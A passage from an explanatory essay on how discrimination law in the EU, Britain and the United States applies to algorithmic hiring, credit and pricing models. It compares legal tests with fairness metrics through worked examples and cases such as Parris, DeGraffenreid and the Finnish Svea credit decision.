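| Measuring disparities | Low | Low, if data protection law allows the data | Low; public bodies may have to do it |
| Choosing among models that never see the characteristic | Fairly low before use, higher after seeing results | Fairly low | Fairly low |
| Using the characteristic only in training | Uncertain | Uncertain; lower if it corrects a proven bias | Uncertain |
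| Separate thresholds by race or sex | High; banned for employment tests | High, except perhaps as a tie-break with individual review | High in hiring; section 158 may help elsewhere |

Measuring the disparity is the safest step everywhere, but it does not reduce it. Among the corrections that do, the safest is to fix a known flaw in the data or target, or choose a better model, before using the model on real applicants. In the United States, this avoids altering anyone's test score or using anyone's race or sex in a decision. In the EU and Britain, an employer defending an indirect discrimination claim already has to show that no less harmful practice would have worked, so courts have little reason to penalise the employer for looking for one.

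European companies still face some risk from the reasoning in *CHEZ*, under which a neutral policy can be direct discrimination if a company adopts it for reasons connected with ethnic origin. A rejected white applicant could make this argument against an employer that chose a model for its selection rates by race. The employer would have a stronger answer if it could show that the old model relied on biased ratings than if those rates were its only reason for the change.

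## Where legal tests and fairness measures differ

A developer who corrects a model for bias usually aims for a numerical target, such as a gap of at most five percentage points between groups' selection rates. Meeting that target does not determine whether the model is lawful, because courts apply different tests.

| | What a court asks | What a fairness measure reports |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Which people are in a comparable situation? | Rates for whichever groups the analyst chose |
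| Size | Does the disadvantage fall particularly on the protected group? | The size of a gap |
| Causation | Did the protected ground, or the practice, cause the disadvantage? | Usually an association between group and outcome |
| Justification | Does the practice serve a legitimate aim, and is it necessary? | Nothing beyond what the formula already assumes |
| Individual | Did this person suffer discrimination? | Usually an average over many people |

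### The comparison group

Suppose an employer's model screens applicants for two jobs. It selects 60% of each group for job X and 20% of each group for job Y.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Job X | 270 of 450 (60%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Job Y | 30 of 150 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 300 of 600 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |

The gap in demographic parity is 15 points. Conditional demographic parity compares only people who share another feature, here the job they applied for, and on this measure there is no gap. The overall difference arises because most of group B applied for the job that is harder to get.

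The right comparison depends on what X and Y are, which cannot be determined from the figures. If they are two advertised jobs and applicants chose freely between them, a court would probably compare applicants within each job. Suppose instead that there is only one job, and X and Y are the labels "priority" and "standard", which the employer's software assigns to applicants before scoring them. The figures are the same, but the label is now part of the practice that group B is challenging, and comparing applicants only within each label would hide the disparity.

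Ignoring which job people applied for can also hide discrimination. Suppose a model selects 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B for job X, and 20% from A and 10% from B for job Y. If 150 people from A apply for X and 450 for Y, while 200 people from B apply for each job, both groups have an overall selection rate of 30%, even though B has a lower rate for each job.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell explain in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that EU courts choose the comparison group based on whom the disputed rule applies to. The Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied throughout Germany, but Bavarian figures were acceptable in a case about Bavaria's civil service. It is less obvious whom a hiring model applies to. For a job that Amazon advertises online, the comparison could include everyone who might see the advertisement,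 everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants.

The choice of comparison group can determine whether discrimination is direct or indirect. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of workplace bans on religious dress. If a court compares religious employees with non-religious ones, only some of the religious employees lose out, which suggests indirect discrimination. If it compares employees whose religion requires certain clothing with everyone else, only the first group loses out, which suggests direct discrimination.

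### The size of the gap

The Court of Justice usually describes a sufficient disadvantage in phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more". When it cites percentages, they are often the share of women among the people a rule disadvantages, rather than selection rates. In *Gerster* (1997), the Court found it sufficient that 87% of part-time workers in the Bavarian civil service were women. An Advocate General had suggested two years earlier that 60% would probably be too low.

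Under the test that Wachter and colleagues call "negative dominance", a rule fails if the protected group makes up most of the people it harms. This works tolerably well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a rule harms 10 of each. The rule passes because Black employees are only half of those harmed, even though it harmed all of the Black employees and only 10% of the white ones.

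Comparing rates between groups, as demographic parity does, immediately shows the difference between them. In *Seymour-Smith*, the British case on unfair dismissal, the Court of Justice called comparing the proportions of each sex the "best approach", but it has not applied this approach consistently.

Fairness audits often apply one threshold to groups of every size. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that this raises false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. An audit should therefore state the smallest gap it could detect. Suppose a large group has a selection rate of 50%. With only 20 applicants from another group, the margin of error is about 22 points, so an auditor could not reliably distinguish a 15-point gap from chance. With 2,000 applicants, the margin is about 2 points.

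A court does not always need data to find that a rule disadvantages a group. In *Schnorbus* (2000), the Court of Justice considered a German rule that gave priority for legal training to people who had done compulsory military or civilian service. Only men had to serve, so the Court could see without statistics that the rule put women at a disadvantage.

### Causation

A gap shows that group and outcome are associated. In *Essop*, the case on the civil service skills test, the UK Supreme Court held that claimants need not explain why a practice harms their group, but must show that the practice caused the harm. American courts can be stricter. When the US Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it also called for "robust causality". *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink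 and Chen, 2025) notes that courts generally want evidence that a disparity comes from the challenged practice rather than from outside factors. In the two-job example, the employer would say that the applicants' own choices caused the gap.

Counterfactual fairness is the fairness measure closest to the "but for" test in *James*, the swimming pool case. A model satisfies this measure if its prediction about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Checking this requires more than changing the entry for sex in the data, because a female applicant might also have studied a different subject or taken no career break if she had been a man. The analyst has to assume which of these features sex influences, and the result depends on those assumptions.

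Sargeant and Magnusson point out that a protected ground can affect a decision in two places, the prediction and what the decision-maker does with it. If a lender predicts a 10% risk of default for a man and a woman but lends only to the man, a test of the predictions will not detect the unequal treatment.

Equal outcomes do not rule out a causal link either. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the effects cancel out. The proposed test calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the first may be treating the groups differently. But a legitimate feature that differs between groups, such as experience, would also produce this result, so a court would still have to decide whether that feature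 was acceptable.

### Justification

Choosing a fairness measure means deciding what can justify unequal selection before hearing the employer's reasons. Weerts and colleagues explain that differences in the recorded outcome, such as who repaid a loan, carry no weight under demographic parity but justify unequal selection under equalised odds. A judge could take either view, depending on how the data came about, and can also consider matters that appear in neither formula, such as how much an alternative would cost. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, the least harmful alternative may be not to use an algorithm at all.

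The measures are also symmetrical, so a 15-point gap counts the same whichever group is behind. Under the law, it can matter which group is behind. In *YS v NK* (2020), a man challenged a cut to certain large pensions. Advocate General Juliane Kokott reasoned that the cut affected mostly men because men still earned more and held more management posts. It did not make that inequality worse, so in her view it needed less justification.

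How a company closes a gap also matters legally. In the two-job example, the employer could achieve demographic parity by selecting 210 people from group A instead of 300, without selecting anyone else from group B. The Court of Justice has opposed this kind of levelling down. In *Cresco* (2019), Austrian law gave a paid holiday on Good Friday only to members of certain churches. The Court held that, until Austria changed the law, employers had to extend the benefit to their other workers rather than withdraw it. An employer with a fixed number of jobs has less room to extend better treatment to everyone, because it cannot select every group at the rate of the most successful one.

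### The individual and the average

New York's financial regulator had to consider both individual decisions and average outcomes when customers complained that the Apple Card discriminated against women. As Chien and colleagues recount, the bank could identify the factors behind each complainant's result, such as income, debts and missed payments. The investigators also used regression to look for a pattern across applicants, and in 2021 they reported no unlawful discrimination. Neither inquiry could replace the other; for example, a lender may treat women well on average and still refuse one woman because of her sex.

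"Individual fairness" requires a model to treat similar people similarly, so someone has to define "similar". If two applicants differ only in that one took five years off to raise children, that person must decide whether the applicants count as similar, which is much the same question a court would face.

Direct discrimination does not require an identifiable victim. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian company's director had said publicly that it would not recruit immigrants. The Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination, although no rejected applicant had come forward. Comparing the company's hiring decisions could have missed the problem, because people deterred by the statement never applied.

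### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate EU discrimination law, because judges decide which groups to compare, how large a disparity must be to count, and whether it is justified. They call this flexibility "contextual equality" and consider it a strength. But this approach has relied on judges and victims noticing discrimination that looks wrong, and people rarely see how a model treats others. They therefore propose a standard statistic that both sides could use in court.

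The statistic is conditional demographic disparity. Take the people who share some legitimate attributes *R*, such as the job they applied for. Let *A*R be the protected group's share of those who got the favourable decision and *D*R its share of those who did not. There is a disparity if

*D*R > *A*R

In the two-job example, group B makes up 46% of all rejected applicants (260 of 560) and 32% of all selected applicants (140 of 440). Within each job, its share is the same among rejected and selected applicants, at 25% for job X and 62.5% for job Y. Averaging these shares across the two jobs, weighted by number of applicants, gives 40% for both rejected and selected applicants, so the disparity disappears.

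The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when the university admitted about 44% of male and 35% of female applicants. In published figures for six departments, women were 46% of the rejected and 32% of the admitted. Conditional on department, they were 40% of the rejected and 42% of the admitted, a small difference in their favour. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. This does not settle whether the university was at fault, since it may have had some say in how many places each department offered.

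Like demographic parity, the statistic can be calculated without data on who would have done the job well or repaid the loan. Wachter and colleagues want courts to see the size of the disparity and not just whether it is statistically significant. They also warn against searching every possible combination of attributes, because some disparities will appear by chance. But the statistic does not determine which attributes belong in *R*, and in many cases that will be the main dispute.

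### The objection to a single metric

Weerts and colleagues argue in their 2023 article, subtitled "Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree", that discrimination law cannot work through a fixed series of questions, because courts reason about the whole situation and their interpretations change. Developers should therefore ask why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right, and who should bear the burden of inequality, before deciding what value a metric should have.

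Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool may have marked women down because past managers underrated them, or partly because fewer women had pursued technical careers. The gap in scores could be the same in both cases, but in the first the employer needs to remove its own prejudice from the data, while in the second it has to decide how far it should make up for inequality that began elsewhere.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which the government resigned in 2021, shows how hard it can be to predict whether a case will be treated as direct or indirect discrimination. The tax authority's fraud-risk model used Dutch citizenship as a factor. The data protection authority analysed this as indirect discrimination, although it looks like direct discrimination. It explained that eligibility depended partly on lawful residence, so the tax authority could have used a less harmful factor that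 combined nationality with residence status.

This describes hard cases well but gives a developer little help with routine ones. A bank that has to choose between two models next week needs figures, even if they cannot settle the legal question.

### Conditional estimation parity

Sargeant and Magnusson take a more mathematical approach, based on British law. They think that comparing predictions is often a mistake, because groups may differ in their true risk. They propose comparing the model's errors:

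error = predicted risk − true risk

Conditional estimation parity holds if people with the same legitimate features have the same average error whatever their protected group:

E[error | group, legitimate features] = E[error | legitimate features]

Suppose borrowers in groups A and B have the same incomes and debts, but their true risks of default are 10% and 15%, respectively, because they differ in something the lender's data omits, such as job security.

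| Predictions for A and B | Errors | Conditional demographic parity | Conditional estimation parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 17% | +2 and +2 points | No | Yes |
| 12% and 12% | +2 and −3 points | Yes | No |
| 10% and 20% | 0 and +5 points | No | No |

If the true risks were equal, the two measures would agree. The legal idea is that a lender should answer for errors in its model, but not for real differences in risk or for luck in whether anyone repays. Sargeant and Magnusson do not expect judges to punish every error, but if the disparity is large enough to matter, they expect a court to examine what the developer did to find and reduce it.

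A feature is "legitimate" if a perfect model of the outcome would include it. A postcode is legitimate for flood insurance because it contains information about the land, but in university admissions it is probably a proxy for race or social background.

Nobody can observe a borrower's true risk, only whether the borrower defaults. A lender can still estimate its average error for a group. If it predicted an average risk of 12% for 1,000 borrowers and 100 of them defaulted, it overestimated their risk by about 2 percentage points on average. But it has no default figures for people it refused, and the outcomes it does have may be misleading. The formulas assume that the decision does not affect the outcome, yet charging one group higher interest may cause more of its members to default.

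### The Finnish credit case

Sargeant and Magnusson apply their measure to a Finnish tribunal's decision of 21 March 2018 about a man who could not get credit for building materials. The lender was Svea Ekonomi, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

Svea combined its own records, the man's credit file and an internal score. The score used population statistics to give points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, first language, age and place of residence. Svea did not ask about his income or finances. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that being male, being young, speaking Finnish and living in a sparsely populated area counted against him.

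Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the tribunal. Svea defended its practice on economic grounds and argued that the law allows different treatment if it has a basis in legislation, an acceptable objective and proportionate means. The tribunal agreed that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. But it held that this means examining a person's own credit history, income and assets, and that a lender may not decide solely on statistics about other people. It then rejected each of the four factors:

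| Factor | The tribunal's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Sex | EU law prohibits its use as an actuarial factor in financial services |
| First language | It divided people along ethnic lines without a compelling reason |
| Age | Not justified here, but possibly relevant for young people with a short credit history |
| Place of residence | Svea had no evidence that averages for an area show what an individual can repay |

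According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, the tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds at once and backed its prohibition with a conditional fine of €100,000. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman later ordered Svea to change how it processed creditworthiness data and to explain the logic of the automated decision to the complainant.

Sargeant and Magnusson argue that Svea should have used legitimate features such as income, debts and employment. The Ombudsman's evidence showed that the model ranked Finnish speakers below Swedish speakers even after accounting for legitimate factors. Because the tribunal had concluded that there should be no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the two groups, the gap in scores must be error, and the model failed conditional estimation parity.

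This analysis explains the tribunal's reasoning well, but it is a weak test of the measure because nobody estimated the true default risks of Finnish and Swedish speakers. It treats a legal judgment about which differences are acceptable as a fact about risk. The problem is clearest for sex, which the paper excludes from the true model because the law prohibits its use, even though a legal ban does not change how often men default. If men defaulted more often than women with the same finances, a score that used sex could have equal errors for both groups and still discriminate directly.

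Despite the decision, some Finnish lenders had still not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law, according to an April 2026 supervision release from the country's financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2026). In a separate review of consumer lenders, FIN-FSA found that some used sex or native language to assess credit risk.

### Whether the law could set a number

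A numerical standard would give developers a clear target and save claimants from having to argue about method. Some institutions and researchers have already moved towards one. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reports that when an organisation uses profiling to select people for closer investigation, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires a check on whether it selects groups in proportion to their numbers. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) predicts that American courts will favour demographic parity, because the four-fifths rule and New York City's audit law are both based on selection rates.

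*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* proposes a two-level version of conditional demographic parity for insurance prices. A model passes the stricter level if no racial group pays a significantly different price after the analyst controls for permitted factors. It passes the looser level if any significant difference stays within a set tolerance. The method assumes the gap is the same for all customers. If Black customers paid $50 more than comparable white customers in cities and $50 less elsewhere, the method could show no gap.

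Whoever chooses the controls can also influence the result, because controlling for a proxy for race tends to shrink the measured gap, as conditioning on the "priority" label did. Wachter and colleagues warn that companies can choose whichever metric makes their system look best. For example, the retrained hiring model discussed earlier would pass the four-fifths rule but had a larger equal-opportunity gap than the original.

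A pass mark may also give false assurance. Once a model reaches it, the company has less reason to keep looking for discrimination, and a rejected applicant may assume there is none. The four-fifths rule illustrates this risk. Chien and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers have given it far more weight than American law does.

A duty to report certain figures therefore seems easier to defend than a rule that a model is lawful if it meets a numerical threshold. In consumer credit, for example, a regulator could specify the statistic to report, the groups to compare and the factors lenders may condition on. Lenders would have less freedom to pick a flattering comparison, and a court could still consider what caused a disparity and whether it was justified. Such a duty would not fix gaps in the law itself. Ralph Richard Banks and three co-authors argue that AI may reinforce group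 inequalities in ways current doctrine is poorly equipped to handle, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026).

### What legal investigators need from researchers

Chien and colleagues examined 15 American lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions over algorithms to see where research could help. Several ended in settlements, so the cases show more about what investigators had to work out than about which statistics judges accept.

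A recurring problem is that a biased score can feed into another score. Renters in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, which screens tenants, partly because its score relied on credit histories, which tend to be worse for Black and Hispanic applicants. They also objected that the score did not properly account for government housing vouchers, which guarantee part of the rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores people with vouchers. Researchers know a good deal about correcting a single score, but much less about measuring how a disparity grows as it passes through several.

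Investigators also rarely have the complete data that academic methods rely on. They may need to reconstruct an old version of a model from fragments of code, or draw conclusions from part of its training data. Missing information about race can affect the remedy too. When Allstate settled a case about insurance prices, it had no record of its policyholders' race, so there was no way to send notices only to the people the settlement covered. Claimants have better access to evidence where the law makes companies report data. Borrowers who sued Navy Federal Credit Union over its mortgage lending, for example, could cite research based on published figures.

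Claimants in the United States must also produce the less discriminatory alternative themselves. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* offers a method for proving, with little data and computing power, that a less discriminatory model exists. The method judges a model's performance by the kind of error that developers typically minimise in training, which makes the comparison harder for a company to dismiss. The company could still object that this error is a poor guide to its profits.

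Sometimes no standard fairness measure fits a legal claim. The Justice Department accused Meta of showing housing advertisements to some groups more than others, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. Selection rates among applicants could not measure this disparity, because people who never see an advertisement do not apply. In the 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to build a system that compares the sex and estimated race of the people eligible to see an advertisement with those of the people who see it, and reduces the difference.

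## People the lists leave out: combined grounds and groups made by algorithms

Meta's system checks the audience for housing advertisements by sex and by estimated race. An employer could check its hiring model in the same way and still miss discrimination against people who share two characteristics. Suppose the model screens 1,000 applicants:

| | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 of 400 | 50% |
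| White women | 208 of 400 | 52% |
| Black men | 78 of 150 | 52% |
| Black women | 13 of 50 | 26% |

The impact ratio is 0.97 for women and 0.89 for Black applicants. Both pass the four-fifths rule, and chance could easily explain both gaps. But Black women succeed half as often as white women or Black men. Their success rate is 25 percentage points below everyone else's, or about 3.5 standard errors.

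The law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw named this problem "intersectionality" in 1989. One of her main examples was a lawsuit against General Motors (GM).

### Claims that combine two grounds

Before 1970, GM's car plant in St. Louis employed one Black woman, a janitor. None of the women who made seats in the plant's cushion room was Black. The plant then hired 154 Black women in four years, 137 of them in 1973. When a recession came in January 1974, GM laid off its newest workers first. About a quarter of the workforce lost their jobs, including every Black woman except the janitor.

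In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Division* (1976), five Black women sued General Motors for discrimination. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held that they could claim for race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It reasoned that a combined claim would be a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. The judge also feared that new classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination" would open Pandora's box. He rejected the sex claim partly because GM had employed women for years, though nearly all of them were white, and told the plaintiffs to take their race claim to another lawsuit against the plant.

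The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit (1977) did not fully accept this reasoning. The women still lost under Title VII because the Supreme Court had just ruled that the statute protects genuine seniority systems even when they prolong the effects of earlier discrimination.

The district judge also worried that Black women would have "greater standing" than Black men, but a man rejected for being a Black man could bring the same kind of claim. Other American courts have since been more receptive to such claims. In 1980 the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that an employer cannot answer a Black woman's claim by pointing to the Black men and white women it has promoted. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Denver let women over 40 sue a casino for discrimination based on sex and age together. California's civil rights laws have explicitly covered combinations of grounds since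 2025.

The Court of Justice of the EU was stricter in *Parris* (2016). David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, had lived with his male partner for more than 30 years. The college's pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was already past that age. A straight colleague of his age could have married in time, and a gay colleague born after 1950 could still register before turning 60. The rule therefore made a survivor's pension impossible only for members who were both gay and older.

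According to a case report in a law journal, *ECJ 24 November 2016, case C-443/15 (Parris), Sex discrimination* (2017), the Court found no discrimination based on sexual orientation, because EU law left Ireland free to decide when to recognise same-sex couples. It rejected the age claim for much the same reason. It then held that a combination of two grounds cannot amount to discrimination if neither does alone. UK Human Rights Blog (2017) reports that Advocate General Kokott had advised the opposite, finding indirect discrimination based on sexual orientation, direct discrimination based on age and, if necessary, indirect discrimination based on the two together.

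A claimant can sometimes avoid *Parris* by choosing a different comparison. In the hiring example, a Black woman could compare herself with white women, whose selection rate was 52%. Because both groups are women, the gap looks like ordinary race discrimination. But the employer would reply that Black men did as well as white women, and a court comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants would see only a small difference.

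EU legislators have since recognised combined grounds, but only for pay. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 defines pay discrimination to include discrimination based on sex combined with any ground in the race and employment directives. Member States had until 7 June 2026 to write it into national law. The directive would not help someone like Parris, whose claim did not involve sex. It also does not require employers to collect data on any ground other than sex, so the pay gaps they report will not show how migrant or disabled women fare.

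Britain has a broader provision that has never taken effect. Section 14 of the Equality Act 2010 would prohibit direct discrimination because of a combination of two characteristics, and the claimant would not have to show that either alone was enough. It covers seven of the nine protected characteristics. According to HR Grapevine (2024), Parliament left out pregnancy and marriage because there was little evidence about how they combine with others. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to bring the section into force (Edwin Coe, *Dual discrimination*), but in April 2026 the official text still marked it as "prospective".

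Section 14 would do little about most models anyway, because it does not cover indirect discrimination. British judges have sometimes combined grounds in indirect discrimination cases without it. The army expected Tilern DeBique, a soldier from St Vincent and a single mother, to be available at all hours, but immigration rules prevented her from bringing a relative to Britain to look after her daughter. An appeal tribunal accepted that her sex and her national origin together put her at a disadvantage.

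Canada's federal human rights statute has expressly covered combinations of grounds since 1998. South Africa's constitution forbids unfair discrimination on "one or more grounds". In *Mahlangu* (2020), the country's Constitutional Court used an intersectional analysis to strike down a rule that denied domestic workers, mostly Black women, compensation for injuries at work.

### Too many groups and too few people

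An auditor who wants to check every combination soon runs out of people. The seven race categories in the 2024 federal standard, two sexes, three age bands and a yes-or-no entry for disability make

7 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 84 groups

If 1,000 applicants were spread evenly across 84 groups, each group would contain about 12 people. With a selection rate of 50%, the margin of error for a group of 12 is about 28 percentage points either way. Real applicants are not spread evenly, so some groups would be empty. If an auditor tested all 84 groups for a gap at the usual 5% level, about four would show a statistically significant gap by chance alone.

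New York City lets employers leave categories that make up less than 2% of the data out of their audits. If the city required audits of all these combinations, and the data were split equally among 84 groups, each group would make up about 1.2% and an employer could leave out all of them.

In 2018 Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a way to check many groups at once. They wanted to prevent what they call "fairness gerrymandering", in which a model satisfies a fairness measure for each characteristic but violates it badly for a combination, as the hiring model does. Their constraint for selection rates is

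(group's share of applicants) × |overall selection rate − group's selection rate| ≤ γ

for every group in a chosen class. The class can include partial combinations, such as all disabled women. In the example, each characteristic can take one of its values or be left open, which gives 8 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 288 combinations. One of them is everybody, so 287 groups remain.

Two algorithms take turns. One trains a model, and the other searches for the group with the largest violation by trying to predict the model's decisions from people's protected characteristics. This works because the decisions are easier to predict when the model treats a group very differently. The first algorithm then adds a penalty for that group's gap and retrains the model. They continue until the search finds no violation above γ. As with Agarwal and colleagues' method, the result is a random mixture of models.

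With enough data, the constraint also holds approximately for new applicants from the same population. The amount needed grows slowly with the number of groups. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate, for every group, the share of all applicants who belong to it and are selected, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within one percentage point. By a standard, cautious bound, the auditor would need about 47,000 applicants for 287 groups and about 88,000 for a million groups.

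Grazioso and colleagues explain that Kearns and his co-authors weight each gap by the group's size because rates for small groups are so unreliable. The price is that small groups get little protection. With γ = 0.01, the limits are:

| Group's share of applicants | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 5% | 20 points |
| 1.2% | 84 points |

The method would catch the hiring model, because Black women are 5% of its applicants and their rate is 24 points below the overall rate. It would miss almost any disparity affecting one of the 84 small groups. A computer can easily list 287 groups, but with dozens of characteristics it has to search using shortcuts, which may miss the worst-treated group.

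In the same year, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a different guarantee, called multicalibration, which requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. If a lender's model gives some people a score of 0.6, about 60% of them should repay in each group in the class, such as disabled women or young Asian men. The algorithm looks for a group and a score where this fails, changes those people's scores to their actual repayment rate, and repeats.

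The process has to end. If the people concerned make up a share *m* of the data and their scores are wrong by δ on average, the correction reduces the mean squared error by *m*δ², and that error cannot fall below zero. Each correction therefore makes the model more accurate on the data used, whereas most fairness constraints reduce accuracy somewhat.

Multicalibration doesn't equalise selection rates, and if the target reflects prejudice, the scores will reproduce that prejudice. It also creates a legal difficulty, because correcting the scores of a group such as disabled Asian women means using their race, sex and disability in the decision, and American law bans employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex.

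The class of groups used in multicalibration can include groups with no legal status, such as phone users of a certain kind in a certain district. Multicalibration protects these groups from scores that are wrong on average, but not from accurate scores whose basis seems absurd.

### Groups that no list mentions

Some Dutch car insurers charged customers more if their apartment number contained a letter, such as 4A or 20C. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that the insurers had found more accidents among people at such addresses. The letter has no obvious connection to driving, but the EU directives give customers no claim unless such addresses stand in for ethnicity or another listed ground.

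Prices can depend on equally odd details. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an online shop that finds that users of one web browser are less attentive to prices, and charges those users more. In 2012, the travel site Orbitz showed Mac users more expensive hotels because they tended to spend more, though it did not charge them more for the same room.

In one example, an electricity company finds that 5% of customers who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have disappeared owing an average of €1,000. It then demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in the group and €100 from other customers. The expected loss is only €50 per group member, and the 95% who would not disappear with debts must still pay the full deposit. If most of the group are poor, the deposit also deepens existing inequality. Birth year reveals age, but the EU directives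 prohibit age discrimination only at work, so they don't protect these customers on that ground.

### Wachter's theory of artificial immutability

Wachter (2022) argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that anti-discrimination law should cover "algorithmic groups". Some of these groups have a familiar description, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others have no name and consist of people whose mouse movements or browsing histories follow a similar pattern.

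Wachter concedes that these groups do not fit the usual reasons for protection. Nobody has oppressed dog owners for generations, and a model does not regard them as inferior. It may also be impossible to say which group is treated better, which makes a comparison difficult. But one purpose of the law, on her account, is to let people plan their lives and get access to jobs, loans and housing. They can do that only if they can influence the criteria by which others judge them. A criterion they cannot influence works like an immutable trait, even if nobody was born with it. Wachter gives five reasons why AI produces such criteria:

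- **Opacity:** people do not know which group they are in or what defines it.
- **Vagueness:** a bank says that it considers online behaviour, but not what good behaviour looks like.
- **Instability:** the criteria change as the model learns from new data.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** a system records things people barely control, such as eye movements in a video interview.
- **Lack of a social concept:** the pattern that defines the group means nothing to a human being.

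Disclosure solves only part of this problem, because a job applicant who learns that the software tracks her eye movements can still do little to change them.

The theory explains that case well but fits others less well. Someone who learns that a shop charges more to users of one browser can switch browsers in a minute, so disclosure would largely solve the problem. The apartment number is stable and easy to understand, and moving house is possible but expensive. Its lack of any sensible connection with driving seems to be the problem, and Wachter treats such a connection as a separate requirement for a good criterion. People also have little control over how a human interviewer forms an impression of them, so much of the argument would apply to decisions without AI.

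Wachter's theory identifies criteria that need a justification and leaves the justification to be settled case by case. She does not claim that every immutable criterion is wrong; a university may select for intelligence, for instance.

### Poverty and social origin

Many lists omit even a group as familiar as poor people. Article 14 of the European Convention and Article 21 of the EU Charter both name property and social origin, and under official European guidance social origin can include poverty and homelessness. Quebec has prohibited discrimination by "social condition" since the 1970s. The EU equality directives and the main American federal statutes contain nothing so broad.

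Pricing models can disadvantage poor people without using income. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an American online shop that charged less in big cities, where customers could go to a competitor, and more in the countryside. Rural Americans are poorer on average, so richer customers paid less, probably without anyone intending it.

Poverty is difficult to list as a protected ground because lenders have to check whether a borrower can afford the loan. A flat ban on using income would make responsible lending impossible. Legislators can avoid this problem by choosing a narrower ground. Since 2016, for example, Ireland has prohibited landlords from turning away tenants because they receive housing assistance. A broader ground such as poverty needs a general defence for decisions that have a good reason.

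### Ways to protect unlisted groups

For AI, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend a semi-closed list of protected grounds with an open possibility of justification. In discrimination law generally, they would prefer the exceptions to be semi-closed too, because examples of acceptable reasons create more certainty. They don't recommend this for AI because no legislator could write useful examples for online prices, policing, hiring and medical diagnosis all at once.

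Supporters of a semi-closed list of protected grounds argue that companies can avoid a closed list, deliberately or by accident, by using features that are not on it, and that a fully open list would give companies too little guidance. With a semi-closed list, a court can compare a new criterion with the listed ones and demand stronger reasons for using it if it reflects similar prejudice. Judges could also come to recognise low income as a suspect ground over several cases.

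They propose a general clause, in each country's constitution or statutes, that people could invoke against companies as well as the state. It would be a safety net alongside the existing directives. They oppose a separate equal-treatment law for AI.

Such a clause might not have lowered anyone's car insurance premium. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted place of residence as an "other status", so an apartment number could perhaps qualify. But the insurer would then need only a reasonable justification, and good accident data might be enough, as good life expectancy data was for Dazure. The customer would gain the right to make the insurer produce that data.

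Legislators can also add grounds or contexts one at a time. In June 2026 Claire Sugden, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, introduced a bill to ban age discrimination in goods and services, where the region has no such protection. *Age Discrimination (Goods, Facilities and Services) Bill Paper* (Barr and Connolly, 2026) lists what the Assembly still has to settle, including which age limits should remain lawful and whether direct discrimination can be justified. This work produces clear rules for a familiar ground, but no legislature will do it for a group made by an algorithm, such as people with a letter in their apartment number.

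Sector rules can deal with such cases because they regulate the practice and do not need to define a group. Since 2022, British home and car insurers have not been allowed to charge renewing customers more than new ones, though no discrimination statute protects loyal customers. The EU's new consumer credit rules bar lenders from using social networks as a source when they assess whether someone can repay. However, a regulator first has to notice the practice, and companies may have switched to another by then.

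Data protection law applies regardless of group. Grazioso and colleagues cite *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used in an automated decision, so that they can contest it. EU consumer law requires online sellers to disclose that they have personalised a price automatically, but not how. Neither rule specifies which criteria are unacceptable. Wachter's "right to reasonable inferences" would partly address this by requiring companies to show in advance that their data are an acceptable basis for the decision, that their inferences are relevant, and that their methods are accurate.

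### Objections to opening the lists

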